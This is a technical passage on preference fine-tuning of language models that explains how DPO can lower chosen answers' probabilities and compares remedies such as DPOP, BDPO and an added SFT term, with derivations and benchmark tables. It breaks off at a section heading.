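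But training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. A parameter's effect on an answer's probability equals its effect on the log-probability multiplied by the probability itself, and this factor cancels the ratio. In DPO's gradient, both log-probabilities have a coefficient of the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The ratio alone therefore doesn't make training unstable.

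Squeezing also describes single steps, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question whether it describes whole training runs. They took the finished DPO model's answers to new prompts and measured whether each half of the gradient had moved the model towards those answers at earlier checkpoints. For prompts like those in training, most of the movement came from the push towards chosen answers. For prompts from another dataset, the push against rejected answers moved the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them only later. The squeezing effect may therefore occur at each step without determining the outcome of training.

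### When displacement does harm

A fall in a chosen answer's probability matters mainly because it can mean that similar answers are losing probability too. The harm depends on what the model writes instead. The fall hardly matters for the chosen answer itself, since an answer with a log-probability of −130 has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁶ and the model would almost never write it word for word anyway.

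Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. This is probably common in open-ended chat, where a request has many good answers. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following. Displacement is harmless in the parcel example too, because probability moves from incomplete replies to complete ones.

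The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason displacement can hurt in maths, where most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. The risk is also greater when both answers in a pair share the property the developer wants to preserve, for example when both are refusals.

The log-probability of the chosen answers falls whether the model shifts towards paraphrases of them or towards complying with unsafe requests. To tell which has happened, developers have to sample answers from the trained model and check them, as Razin and colleagues did when they measured refusal rates.

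### Changing the preference term

Adding an SFT term is the best-known remedy, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little displacement when this term is used. Other remedies change how the preference term treats the two answers.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024 in a paper on their Smaug models, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen answer falls below its reference probability:

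$$m_{\text{DPOP}} = \beta(\rho_w - \rho_l) - \kappa\beta \max(0, -\rho_w)$$

The earlier pair, with log-ratios of −5 and −10, has a DPO margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.378 at β = 0.1. Under DPOP with κ = 5, the margin becomes −2 and the weight 0.881, and the upward push on the chosen answer is six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. DPOP is the same as DPO when the chosen answer is above its reference probability.

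DPOP's penalty doesn't rule out the bad solution in the three-answer example, where the chosen answer rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and c takes the other 0.50. The penalty is zero because the chosen answer's probability hasn't fallen. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, saw this in a toy model with four answers per prompt. DPOP kept the chosen answers from falling, but probability still moved to answers outside the pairs.

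Their alternative, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \alpha\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With α = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so pushing the rejected answer's probability to zero is no longer enough to minimise the loss. The loss on a single pair is lowest only when the chosen answer has all the probability, which in the three-answer example leaves c with none.

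The mixture also limits how far the chosen answer can fall. If training never raises the loss on a pair, the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)$ stays at or above its starting value, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. Since the mixture is at least $(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, it follows that

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \geq (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

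At α = 0.5, the chosen answer keeps at least half its starting probability. The guarantee is weaker in real training, because a step that lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs can raise the loss on some of them.

Cho and colleagues compared the losses on Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the total IFEval score at two model sizes and GSM8K accuracy at the smaller one.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
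|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scores highest in every column, but the margins are small and each figure comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points. The results suggest that preventing displacement doesn't lower scores on these tests and may raise them slightly.

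A different approach replaces the KL penalty from which DPO derives. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties that average a function $f(t)$ over the reference policy's answers, where $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability. The paper proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if the minimum of $f$ is at $t = 1$ or above, but does not prove that this condition is sufficient. DPO fails the condition because the KL penalty uses $f(t) = t \log t$, which has its minimum at about $t = 0.37$. The proposed replacement, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

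The simplest change is Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO, which gives the rejected answer its own, smaller β to weaken the downward push relative to the upward one. It beat plain DPO on maths problems. But on a poem-writing task with the chosen answer's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's β below about 0.08 brought no consistent further gain. Yan and colleagues warn that lowering it too far makes the method behave like SFT.

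Wang and colleagues likewise found that removing the push against rejected answers early in training lowered win rates on AlpacaEval. A schedule that gradually shifted emphasis from raising the probability of chosen answers to lowering that of rejected ones did better than DPO, so the timing of the downward push may matter more than keeping it weak.

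## The case for keeping demonstrations in the loss

Flex-DPO and BDPO change how DPO compares two answers, and are meant to keep the chosen answer probable. An SFT term is a second loss added to the unchanged comparison, and it falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more probable. The case for adding it rests on a theorem and on experiments, where the gains range from large in school maths to almost zero in chat.

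### Optimising against an adversarial reward

In their work on overoptimisation, Liu and colleagues trace DPO's failures to answers that nobody has compared, because a reward function can fit all the labels and still rate such an answer too highly. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), looks for the policy that does best when an adversary picks the reward function:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

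Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r)$ is the reward model's average loss on the labels. The answer $y$ comes from the policy, and $y_0$ comes from a baseline policy, such as the distribution of chosen answers. The adversary minimises the whole expression in braces. Contradicting the labels raises the first part, while giving the policy's answers low rewards reduces the second, and the coefficient η sets the trade-off between the two. The baseline is necessary because the labels give information only about differences between rewards, so without it the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without contradicting any label.

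In the parcel example with three replies, people compared A with B and never saw C, which stands for every other reply. The adversary can give C the lowest possible reward without raising the loss on the labels, so moving towards C does not benefit the policy.

### From the adversary to an SFT term

A search over policies and reward functions together would be impractical for a language model. Liu and colleagues simplify it in two steps.

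They first exchange the maximum and the minimum. A theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1953 allows this under certain conditions on the set of reward functions. The conditions hold, for example, if the set is compact and convex, where convex means that every mixture of two reward functions in the set also belongs to it. After the exchange, the policy responds to a reward function that is already fixed. This inner problem is the KL-regularised maximisation from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, so its solution $\pi_r$ has the same closed form. Its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which leaves

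$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_0)\big]\Big\}$$

The second step writes the reward as the implicit reward of its own best policy, $\pi_r$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, as DPO does. The two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ then cancel. Apart from a constant that depends only on the reference policy, what remains in the expectation is $-\beta \log \pi_r(y_0 \mid x)$. The same substitution turns the reward model's loss into the DPO loss, so the whole problem becomes

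$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

The last part is an SFT term with λ = ηβ. It adds no computation when the baseline answers are the chosen ones, because DPO already needs their log-probabilities. In the earlier example with answers a, b and c, the term removes the bad solutions and leaves only the policy that always gives a.

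The derivation allows other baselines. If $y_0$ came from the reference policy, the SFT term would equal $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so it would penalise the policy for no longer giving answers that the SFT model gave. Liu and colleagues use the chosen answers in their experiments, as do most later studies. The SFT term is therefore usually computed on the preferred answer in each pair rather than on the original demonstrations.

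### The coverage assumption and the guarantee

The guarantee compares RPO's policy with any other policy π that the dataset covers. For a candidate reward function $r$, let $e_r$ be the true difference between two answers' rewards minus the difference that $r$ gives them. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\pi_{\text{base}}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e_r^2]}}\right\}$$

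The numerator is the average error on comparisons between π's answers and the baseline's. The denominator is the typical error on the pairs in the dataset. $C$ is small when every reward function that is accurate on the dataset is also accurate on π's answers. It is infinite when a reward function can match the truth on every pair in the dataset and still undervalue π's answers relative to the baseline's.

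In the parcel example, a dataset that compares replies with and without a delivery date covers a policy that always gives the date, but not one that offers a refund, even if customers would prefer the refund. The theorem's main attraction is that it doesn't require the dataset to cover bad answers, since no dataset could include every kind of nonsense.

Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward, $N$ the number of pairs and $R$ the range of possible rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, RPO's policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

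$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

where ι grows with the complexity of the set of reward functions. The shortfall therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and four times as many pairs halve the bound.

The constants are too large for the bound to be very useful for real datasets. Suppose $R = 3$, which means people prefer the best answer to the worst 95% of the time. Take $C = 1$ and ι = 10, which would be optimistic for a large neural network, and ignore the KL part. With 60,000 pairs the bound is about 22, although no two policies can differ by more than 3. It would take 3.3 million pairs to bring the bound below 3.

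The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the set of reward functions satisfies the conditions for the exchange. Nobody has shown that the implicit rewards of a language model satisfy those conditions. The result gives a good reason to expect an SFT term to help, and it shows which data the term depends on, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained model.

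### Gradient size and gradient direction

Liu and colleagues don't rely on β alone because it only rescales each pair's gradient, while the SFT term changes its direction. That is true for a single pair, but across a batch β also changes the direction of the total gradient, because it changes the pairs' relative weights. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 10 in log-ratio in one pair and trails by 10 in another. The second pair has 2.7 times the weight of the first at β = 0.1 and 148 times at β = 0.5.

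What β can't do is separate the push on the chosen answer from the push on the rejected one. The formula for interference between similar answers shows why this matters. With an SFT term, a small training step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$(\beta w + \lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 - \beta w\, g_w \cdot g_l$$

where $w$ is the pair's weight and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The chosen answer gains probability whenever

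$$\lambda > \beta w \left(\frac{g_w \cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} - 1\right)$$

In the earlier example, the gradients had lengths 1 and 3 and a dot product of 1.5, and both answers lost probability. The threshold for λ there is half of $\beta w$. At β = 0.1 and $w$ = 0.5, the chosen answer's probability rises for any λ above 0.025, and the rejected answer's keeps falling as long as λ is below 0.25. Changing β can't produce the same effect, because β multiplies both pushes equally.

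### Results in chat

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. One started from a Mistral SFT checkpoint and used the UltraFeedback preference data. The other started from a Gemma SFT checkpoint and used a smaller mixture of about 7,000 pairs. DPO and RPO shared every other setting. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

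| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SFT only | 5.09 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| Mistral, DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| Mistral, RPO | 7.38 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Gemma, SFT only | 7.27 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

RPO leads in every row, but its lead over DPO is small compared with DPO's lead over SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, the Gemma models trained with RPO and DPO are practically tied.

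GPT-4 also compared the models' answers directly on held-out prompts from the training datasets. RPO beat DPO 56% of the time in the Mistral series and 54% in the Gemma series. Each figure comes from only 150 prompts, because Liu and colleagues discarded unusable verdicts from an original 200. A 56% win rate on 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 64%. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that RPO produces better answers.

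In both series, the log-probability of the chosen answers stayed notably higher under RPO than under DPO, as the SFT term was meant to ensure. This improved the chat answers only slightly.

The same Gemma checkpoint gained more in maths. RPO, with an SFT term averaged over tokens, scored 49.9% on GSM8K, against 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the SFT model. RPO also led DPO by 79.1% to 75.7% on ARC's easier science questions. The two were level on the harder ones and on a set of basic programming tasks.

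### Results in maths and science questions

The largest reported effect of an SFT term comes from the iterative method of Pang and colleagues. They sampled 30 solutions from Llama 2 for each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, forming up to ten pairs per problem and about 55,000 to 60,000 in all. They also included the dataset's human-written solution among the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one chosen answer.

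The method was applied to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and to MATH. The table gives accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

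The combined loss beats both SFT alone and DPO alone on all three tasks, but the contribution of each term varies by task. On GSM8K, SFT alone gains 9.6 points, DPO alone gains 6.2, and the combined loss gains 17.5. On MATH, SFT alone gains 4.3 points and the combined loss gains 5.2, while DPO alone makes the model slightly worse. On ARC-Challenge, DPO alone gains 5 points and the combined loss gains 7. Adding the SFT term to DPO therefore improves the result by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 2 on ARC-Challenge, with the same model and nearly the same procedure.

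SFT on the human-written GSM8K solutions reached 63.5%, less than SFT on the model's own correct solutions. In these experiments, then, the SFT term in large part trains the model to repeat its own correct solutions more reliably.

Pang and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities during training on GSM8K. The chosen solutions lost probability under plain DPO, and lost more when training started from the SFT checkpoint. With the SFT term, they gained probability from either starting point. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew in all four runs, so it would not have distinguished the runs that reached 73% accuracy from those that reached about 61%.

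Displacement seems to explain DPO's poor results in these curves, but it fits the other tasks less well. On MATH, the chosen solutions' log-probabilities rose slightly under plain DPO, and accuracy still did not improve. The SFT term must have done something there besides preventing a fall in those log-probabilities.

Later rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. In each round, the latest model generated new solutions and served as both the starting point and the reference policy for training. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so fresh solutions from a better model helped more than extra pairs from the old one. Taking the most common answer from 32 solutions to each problem raised the final model's accuracy to 88.7%, compared with 70.7% for the original model under the same rule. None of the later rounds was tested without the SFT term, so the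 evidence for the term comes entirely from the first round.

Pang and colleagues took their pairs mostly from the model being trained, and they say it is unclear whether the term is necessary for answers from other models. They also note that they did not test open-ended instructions, which have no single correct answer.

### Maths with a long SFT stage first

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading the results. Like Pang and colleagues, they sampled 30 solutions per problem, paired right answers with wrong ones and repeated the process with the improved model. They describe their main change to DPO as masking the Python interpreter's messages out of the loss, because the policy didn't write them.

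Two Gemma models first went through SFT on 510,000 worked solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, preference training then raised accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to 86.3% for the newer 9-billion-parameter one. On MATH, the smaller model improved from 46.1% to 51.2% and the larger one from 51.0% to 54.5%.

A long SFT stage on the right kind of problem may teach much of what the SFT term taught Llama 2, such as how to set out a solution and finish it correctly. Pang and colleagues' control counts against this idea, since the SFT term still added 12.8 points after SFT on the chosen solutions. But that SFT stage used only solutions the model could already write. The two studies differ in models, tools and training data, so we can't tell from their gains how much an SFT term would have added in the second study.

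### Why the published weights are not comparable

Pang and colleagues give the SFT loss a weight of 1, Liu and colleagues 0.005 and Yuan and colleagues 0.03, but much of the difference comes from how each study scales that loss. Pang and colleagues average the loss over tokens, so on a 200-token answer their weight of 1 equals 0.005 on a summed loss, the same weight Liu and colleagues report for their chat models. In their maths experiment, Liu and colleagues switched to an averaged loss with a weight of 0.2. On a 200-token answer, this equals 0.001 on a summed loss, one-fifth of the weight for their chat models, even though the stated weight is 40 times larger.

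The size of the DPO gradient also matters. At the start of training, DPO raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a gradient coefficient of β/2. The table shows each weight as the equivalent λ on a summed loss for a 200-token answer and compares it with β/2.

| Experiment | Printed weight | Scaling | β | Equivalent λ | Share of DPO's initial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 1 | Averaged | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10% |
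| Liu and colleagues, Mistral chat | 0.005 | Summed | 0.01 | 0.005 | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma chat | 0.005 | Summed | 0.05 | 0.005 | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma maths | 0.2 | Averaged | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama chat | 0.03 | Probably averaged | 0.01 | 0.00015 | 3% |

Some entries in the table are inferences. Liu and colleagues label the values in the β column "eta", but they match the usual β for these models, not the SFT weight in the text. It is also unclear whether 0.005 is the whole weight or the coefficient η, which their formula multiplies by β. If it is η, the share would be 1% for both chat models. The visible change in the log-probability curves better fits the larger shares that follow if 0.005 is the whole weight. If Yuan and colleagues summed the loss as their formula shows, their share would be 600%, not 3%.

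The shares also change during training, because the DPO push shrinks as the margin grows and the SFT push doesn't. Suppose the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 10 in the Gemma maths experiment. At β = 0.5, the margin is 5 and DPO's coefficient has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0033. The SFT term, which began at 0.4% of the DPO push, is now about 30% of it. A small SFT weight can therefore matter a lot on pairs the model has already learned to rank.

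Averaging also gives each token of a 20-token answer ten times as much influence as a token in a 200-token answer, whereas a summed loss treats all tokens alike. Two developers who use the same loss weight can therefore train models that differ in how closely they copy short answers, if one averages and the other sums.

### A sweep over the weight

Yuan and colleagues tested λ values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a Llama-3-8B model trained with UltraFeedback. The best value, 0.03, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the unadjusted win rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of validation pairs in which the policy preferred the chosen answer rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%.

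Even this modest gain is probably an overestimate, because the best λ was chosen by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the same test used to report the result. With 805 questions, the highest of five similar scores will usually beat the baseline a little by luck.

The sweep shows that more imitation isn't always better in chat. The best value was near the bottom of the range, where the imitation term can change the policy only slightly. This agrees with the small chat gains in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

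### Video and speech

Outside text, developers have used the SFT term mainly to keep training from breaking down. In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video. Such models don't give a video's probability directly, so DPO for video uses the model's prediction error when it tries to remove noise added to the video. A smaller error counts as a higher probability. The SFT term is the squared error on the chosen video, multiplied by a weight $r$.

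Under plain DPO, the errors on chosen and rejected videos rose together, much as both answers can lose probability in text. The model's output eventually collapsed into grid-like blur. With the weight $r$ at 25, training was still unstable and quality kept falling. At 50 the scores fluctuated without a steady decline, and from 125 upwards training was smooth and quality improved. These weights are not directly comparable with the much smaller ones used for text, because they multiply a different quantity and β was 500.

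Du and colleagues use a weight that always equals DPO's own coefficient, so the chosen video gets twice the push of the rejected one. Unlike a fixed weight, this one shrinks as the margin grows, so training doesn't turn into plain imitation on pairs the model has learned.

Human raters compared videos of human activity generated from a starting image. They judged the new model's video quality better than plain DPO's in 262 cases, worse in 129 and equal in 104. The conditions favoured imitation, because the rejected videos were the model's own attempts and the chosen ones were true demonstrations, real footage much better than anything the model could produce.

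The SFT term also had a drawback, because it removed more than half of the motion that DPO had added to videos generated from text alone. An automatic measure of motion rose from 0.342 for the original model to 0.496 after DPO, but only to 0.406 when the SFT term was included, about the same as the 0.408 from SFT alone.

In *Bridging Data, Reasoning, and Alignment*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an SFT term to the DPO loss for a speech system that reads a dialogue, reasons about how the next line should sound and then speaks it. They sampled ten candidates per prompt and had a language model rank them in a knockout tournament, which produced 9,000 preference pairs. After SFT, the word error rate, measured with a speech recogniser, was 3.03%. DPO reduced it to 2.98%, and DPO with the SFT term reduced it to 2.71%.

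Hu and colleagues state that the term improved every metric, but in their results similarity to the target speaker's voice fell from 0.378 to 0.373, and one of four listener ratings fell from 2.15 to 2.08. They also blame plain DPO for a slight loss of intelligibility, although the error rate had fallen slightly. The only sizeable change is the lower word error rate, and they don't give the weight that produced it.

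### Large text models that keep the term

The Nemotron-4 team kept a weighted SFT loss during DPO, and Meta did the same for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the SFT term on chosen answers a weight of 0.2. The developers used this term to keep answers in the right format and to stop chosen answers from losing probability. Under the same conversion as before, 0.2 could mean λ = 0.2 on a summed loss or 0.001 on an averaged one, so another developer can't copy the setting without knowing the scaling.

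Preserving formatting is a sensible reason to keep an SFT term in the loss. Every chosen answer has to end properly and follow the model's conventions, and nearly every rejected answer does too. DPO trains only on the difference between the two, so it does little to preserve what they share. An SFT term preserves these shared features directly, even when the chosen answer is otherwise unremarkable.

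### What too much imitation costs

The main objection to the SFT term is that it brings back the problem preference training was supposed to solve. A chosen answer is only the winner of one comparison, and the term trains the model to copy all of it, including its faults.

In the earlier parcel example, the reference policy gives the delivery date in 70% of its replies, and people prefer a reply with the date to one without it 80% of the time. If every pair contains one reply of each kind, the chosen reply includes the date in 80% of pairs, and an SFT term on its own would train the policy to give the date in 80% of its replies. A second trait, padding, appears in half of the reference policy's replies, and people favour it in 60% of comparisons. The table gives the policy that minimises the combined loss at β = 0.1.

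| λ | Replies with the date | Padded replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 68% |
| 1 | 83% | 61% |

At λ = 1, the policy leaves out the date in 17% of its replies because it imitates the comparisons that people got wrong. At λ = 0.1, however, it still nearly always gives the date, and DPO no longer turns a slight preference for padding into padding in nearly every reply. The term restrains weak preferences much more than strong ones, which helps when the weak preferences are biases but hurts when they are real but subtle judgements of quality.

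Automatic labels cause a similar problem. In the ARC-Challenge experiment, a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Pang and colleagues acknowledged this noise and still found a gain. Before training, Xiong and colleagues removed solutions in which the model ignored an error message from the interpreter and wrote down a memorised answer. Such filtering matters more when the loss includes an SFT term, because that term trains the model to reproduce faults in the chosen solution, including those shared with the rejected solution, which DPO alone may not reinforce.

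The chosen answers can also be sound but worse than what the model already writes, as Olmo 3's probably were. In translation, by contrast, the chosen answers were the best of three candidates, and removing the SFT term from CPO's loss lowered quality.

The quality of the chosen answers and the number of acceptable alternatives together explain much of why the term helps more on some tasks than on others. It helped most on GSM8K, where a checker had confirmed each final answer and most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. It helped least in chat, where the chosen answer is one of many good replies and moving probability to another good reply does no harm.

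## The case that preference training is imitation in another form

An SFT term and a DPO update both raise the probability of the chosen answer. Some researchers conclude that the two kinds of training are more alike than their formulas suggest, and that DPO works mainly by teaching the model to imitate the chosen answers. If so, the quality of those answers should limit how good the model can become.

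### SFT as a search for a reward

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive the SFT loss from the maximisation behind DPO. They begin with a policy that should match the demonstrators' distribution $\pi_E$ without moving far from the pre-trained model, which serves as the reference policy. For whole answers, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) + \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

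Here $D_f$ is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. Each measure in the family comes from a convex function $f$, and KL divergence is one of them. Any f-divergence can also take the form of an optimisation over reward functions, which turns the problem, apart from its sign, into

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[f^*(-r(x,y))\big] + \max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

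where $f^*(t) = \max_u\{ut - f(u)\}$. The inner maximisation is the RLHF objective, so its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Wang and colleagues choose the total variation distance and take $f^*(t) = t$. Writing the reward as an implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$ makes the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel, as in the derivation of the SFT term, and leaves

$$\min_r\; -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

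The reference policy is frozen, so this is SFT multiplied by β. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO both search the set of policies that are optimal for some reward function. SFT fits the reward to the demonstrations, and DPO fits it to the preference labels.

Implicit rewards are a weaker link between supervised fine-tuning and preference training than they seem. Every policy that gives some probability to the same answers as the reference policy is optimal for some reward, namely its own implicit reward. Any loss function on policies is therefore also a loss function on rewards, and minimising two different losses over the same set of policies can produce different results.

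Wang and colleagues also argue from the derivation that SFT lacks a KL constraint. The objective began with a KL penalty, but the reference policy ends up contributing only a constant, which does not affect the gradient. The penalty's disappearance has a simpler explanation. For total variation, $f^*(t) = t$ holds only when $t$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and implicit rewards can easily leave that range. Using $f^*(t) = t$ everywhere corresponds to a stricter measure, which is zero if the policy equals the demonstrators' distribution and infinite otherwise, so the KL penalty cannot change which policy is optimal.

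### Gentler versions of SFT

Even if the derivation is loose, SFT may move a model too far from its pre-trained state. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to limit this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, running SFT on the UltraChat dialogues and then DPO on UltraFeedback. One was to lower the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama and 10⁻⁶ for Mistral.

The other was to use an f-divergence that keeps the reference policy in the gradient. Let $u$ be a demonstration's log-ratio plus an estimate of the remaining reward terms. The Pearson divergence gives the objective $u - u^2/4$, which peaks at $u = 2$, so training stops raising a demonstration's probability there. The squared Hellinger distance gives $u/(1+u)$. Its slope falls from 1 at $u = 0$ to 0.25 at $u = 1$, so the gradient shrinks as the demonstration becomes more likely. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval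 2.

| SFT stage | Llama, after SFT | Llama, after DPO | Mistral, after SFT | Mistral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Lower learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

Mistral's gain of 5.9 points from a lower learning rate is large enough to matter. But the learning rate may not be the only difference, because the models in the top row are public checkpoints and Wang and colleagues trained the others. The new objectives add at most another 2.1 points, which is close to the noise on a test of 805 questions. Models trained with these objectives are slightly worse before DPO but slightly better after it, so the score after SFT is a poor guide to which checkpoint to use for DPO.

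If the two losses trained the model toward the same goal, alternating between them should do little harm. Wang and colleagues split both datasets into four parts and alternated SFT with DPO. The win rate was 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three DPO stages, but it fell back to about 5% after the SFT stage that followed each one. The last DPO stage did not raise it again. They also minimised both losses together on UltraFeedback, automatically adjusting the weight on DPO, and got poor results at every setting they tried.

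Imitation should produce the drop after each SFT stage. SFT trains the model towards the demonstrators' distribution regardless of the starting model, and these demonstrators' answers win about 5% of comparisons. DPO's target depends on the reference policy and on different data. The experiment therefore shows that the two stages had different targets, but part of the conflict comes from the datasets rather than the losses.

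### Demonstrations against the model's own answers

DPO is much closer to SFT when both losses use the same demonstrations. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, prove that DPO starts out as SFT with a smaller step when each demonstration is the chosen answer and the model being trained writes the rejected one.

Take one prompt with a finite set of possible answers. The model gives each answer a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the vector of scores $z$ into probabilities. Chosen answers come from the demonstrators' distribution $q$, and rejected answers come independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An answer's log-probability is its score minus a normalising term that is the same for every answer, so this term cancels in the margin:

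$$m = \beta\big[(z_w - z_l) - (z^{\text{ref}}_w - z^{\text{ref}}_l)\big]$$

Let $e_y$ be the vector with 1 in the position of answer $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the scores is

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(e_{y_w} - e_{y_l})$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every weight is ½. The average of $e_{y_w}$ over the demonstrations is $q$, and the average of $e_{y_l}$ over the model's samples is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Therefore

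$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q)$$

For SFT, the gradient of $-\log \pi(y_w)$ with respect to the scores is $\pi - e_{y_w}$, and its average at the start of training is $\pi_{\text{ref}} - q$. The expected DPO gradient is exactly β/2 times this average SFT gradient.

Suppose the model gives the delivery date in 70% of its replies about late parcels and the demonstrators give it in 90%. The SFT gradient on the score for giving the date is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. In DPO, the demonstrator gives the date and the model omits it in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. In the other pairs, both replies give the date or both omit it, so their contributions cancel. At β = 0.1, the pairs that differ contribute −0.05 × (0.27 − 0.07) = −0.01, which is β/2 times the SFT gradient.

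### Why the match ends

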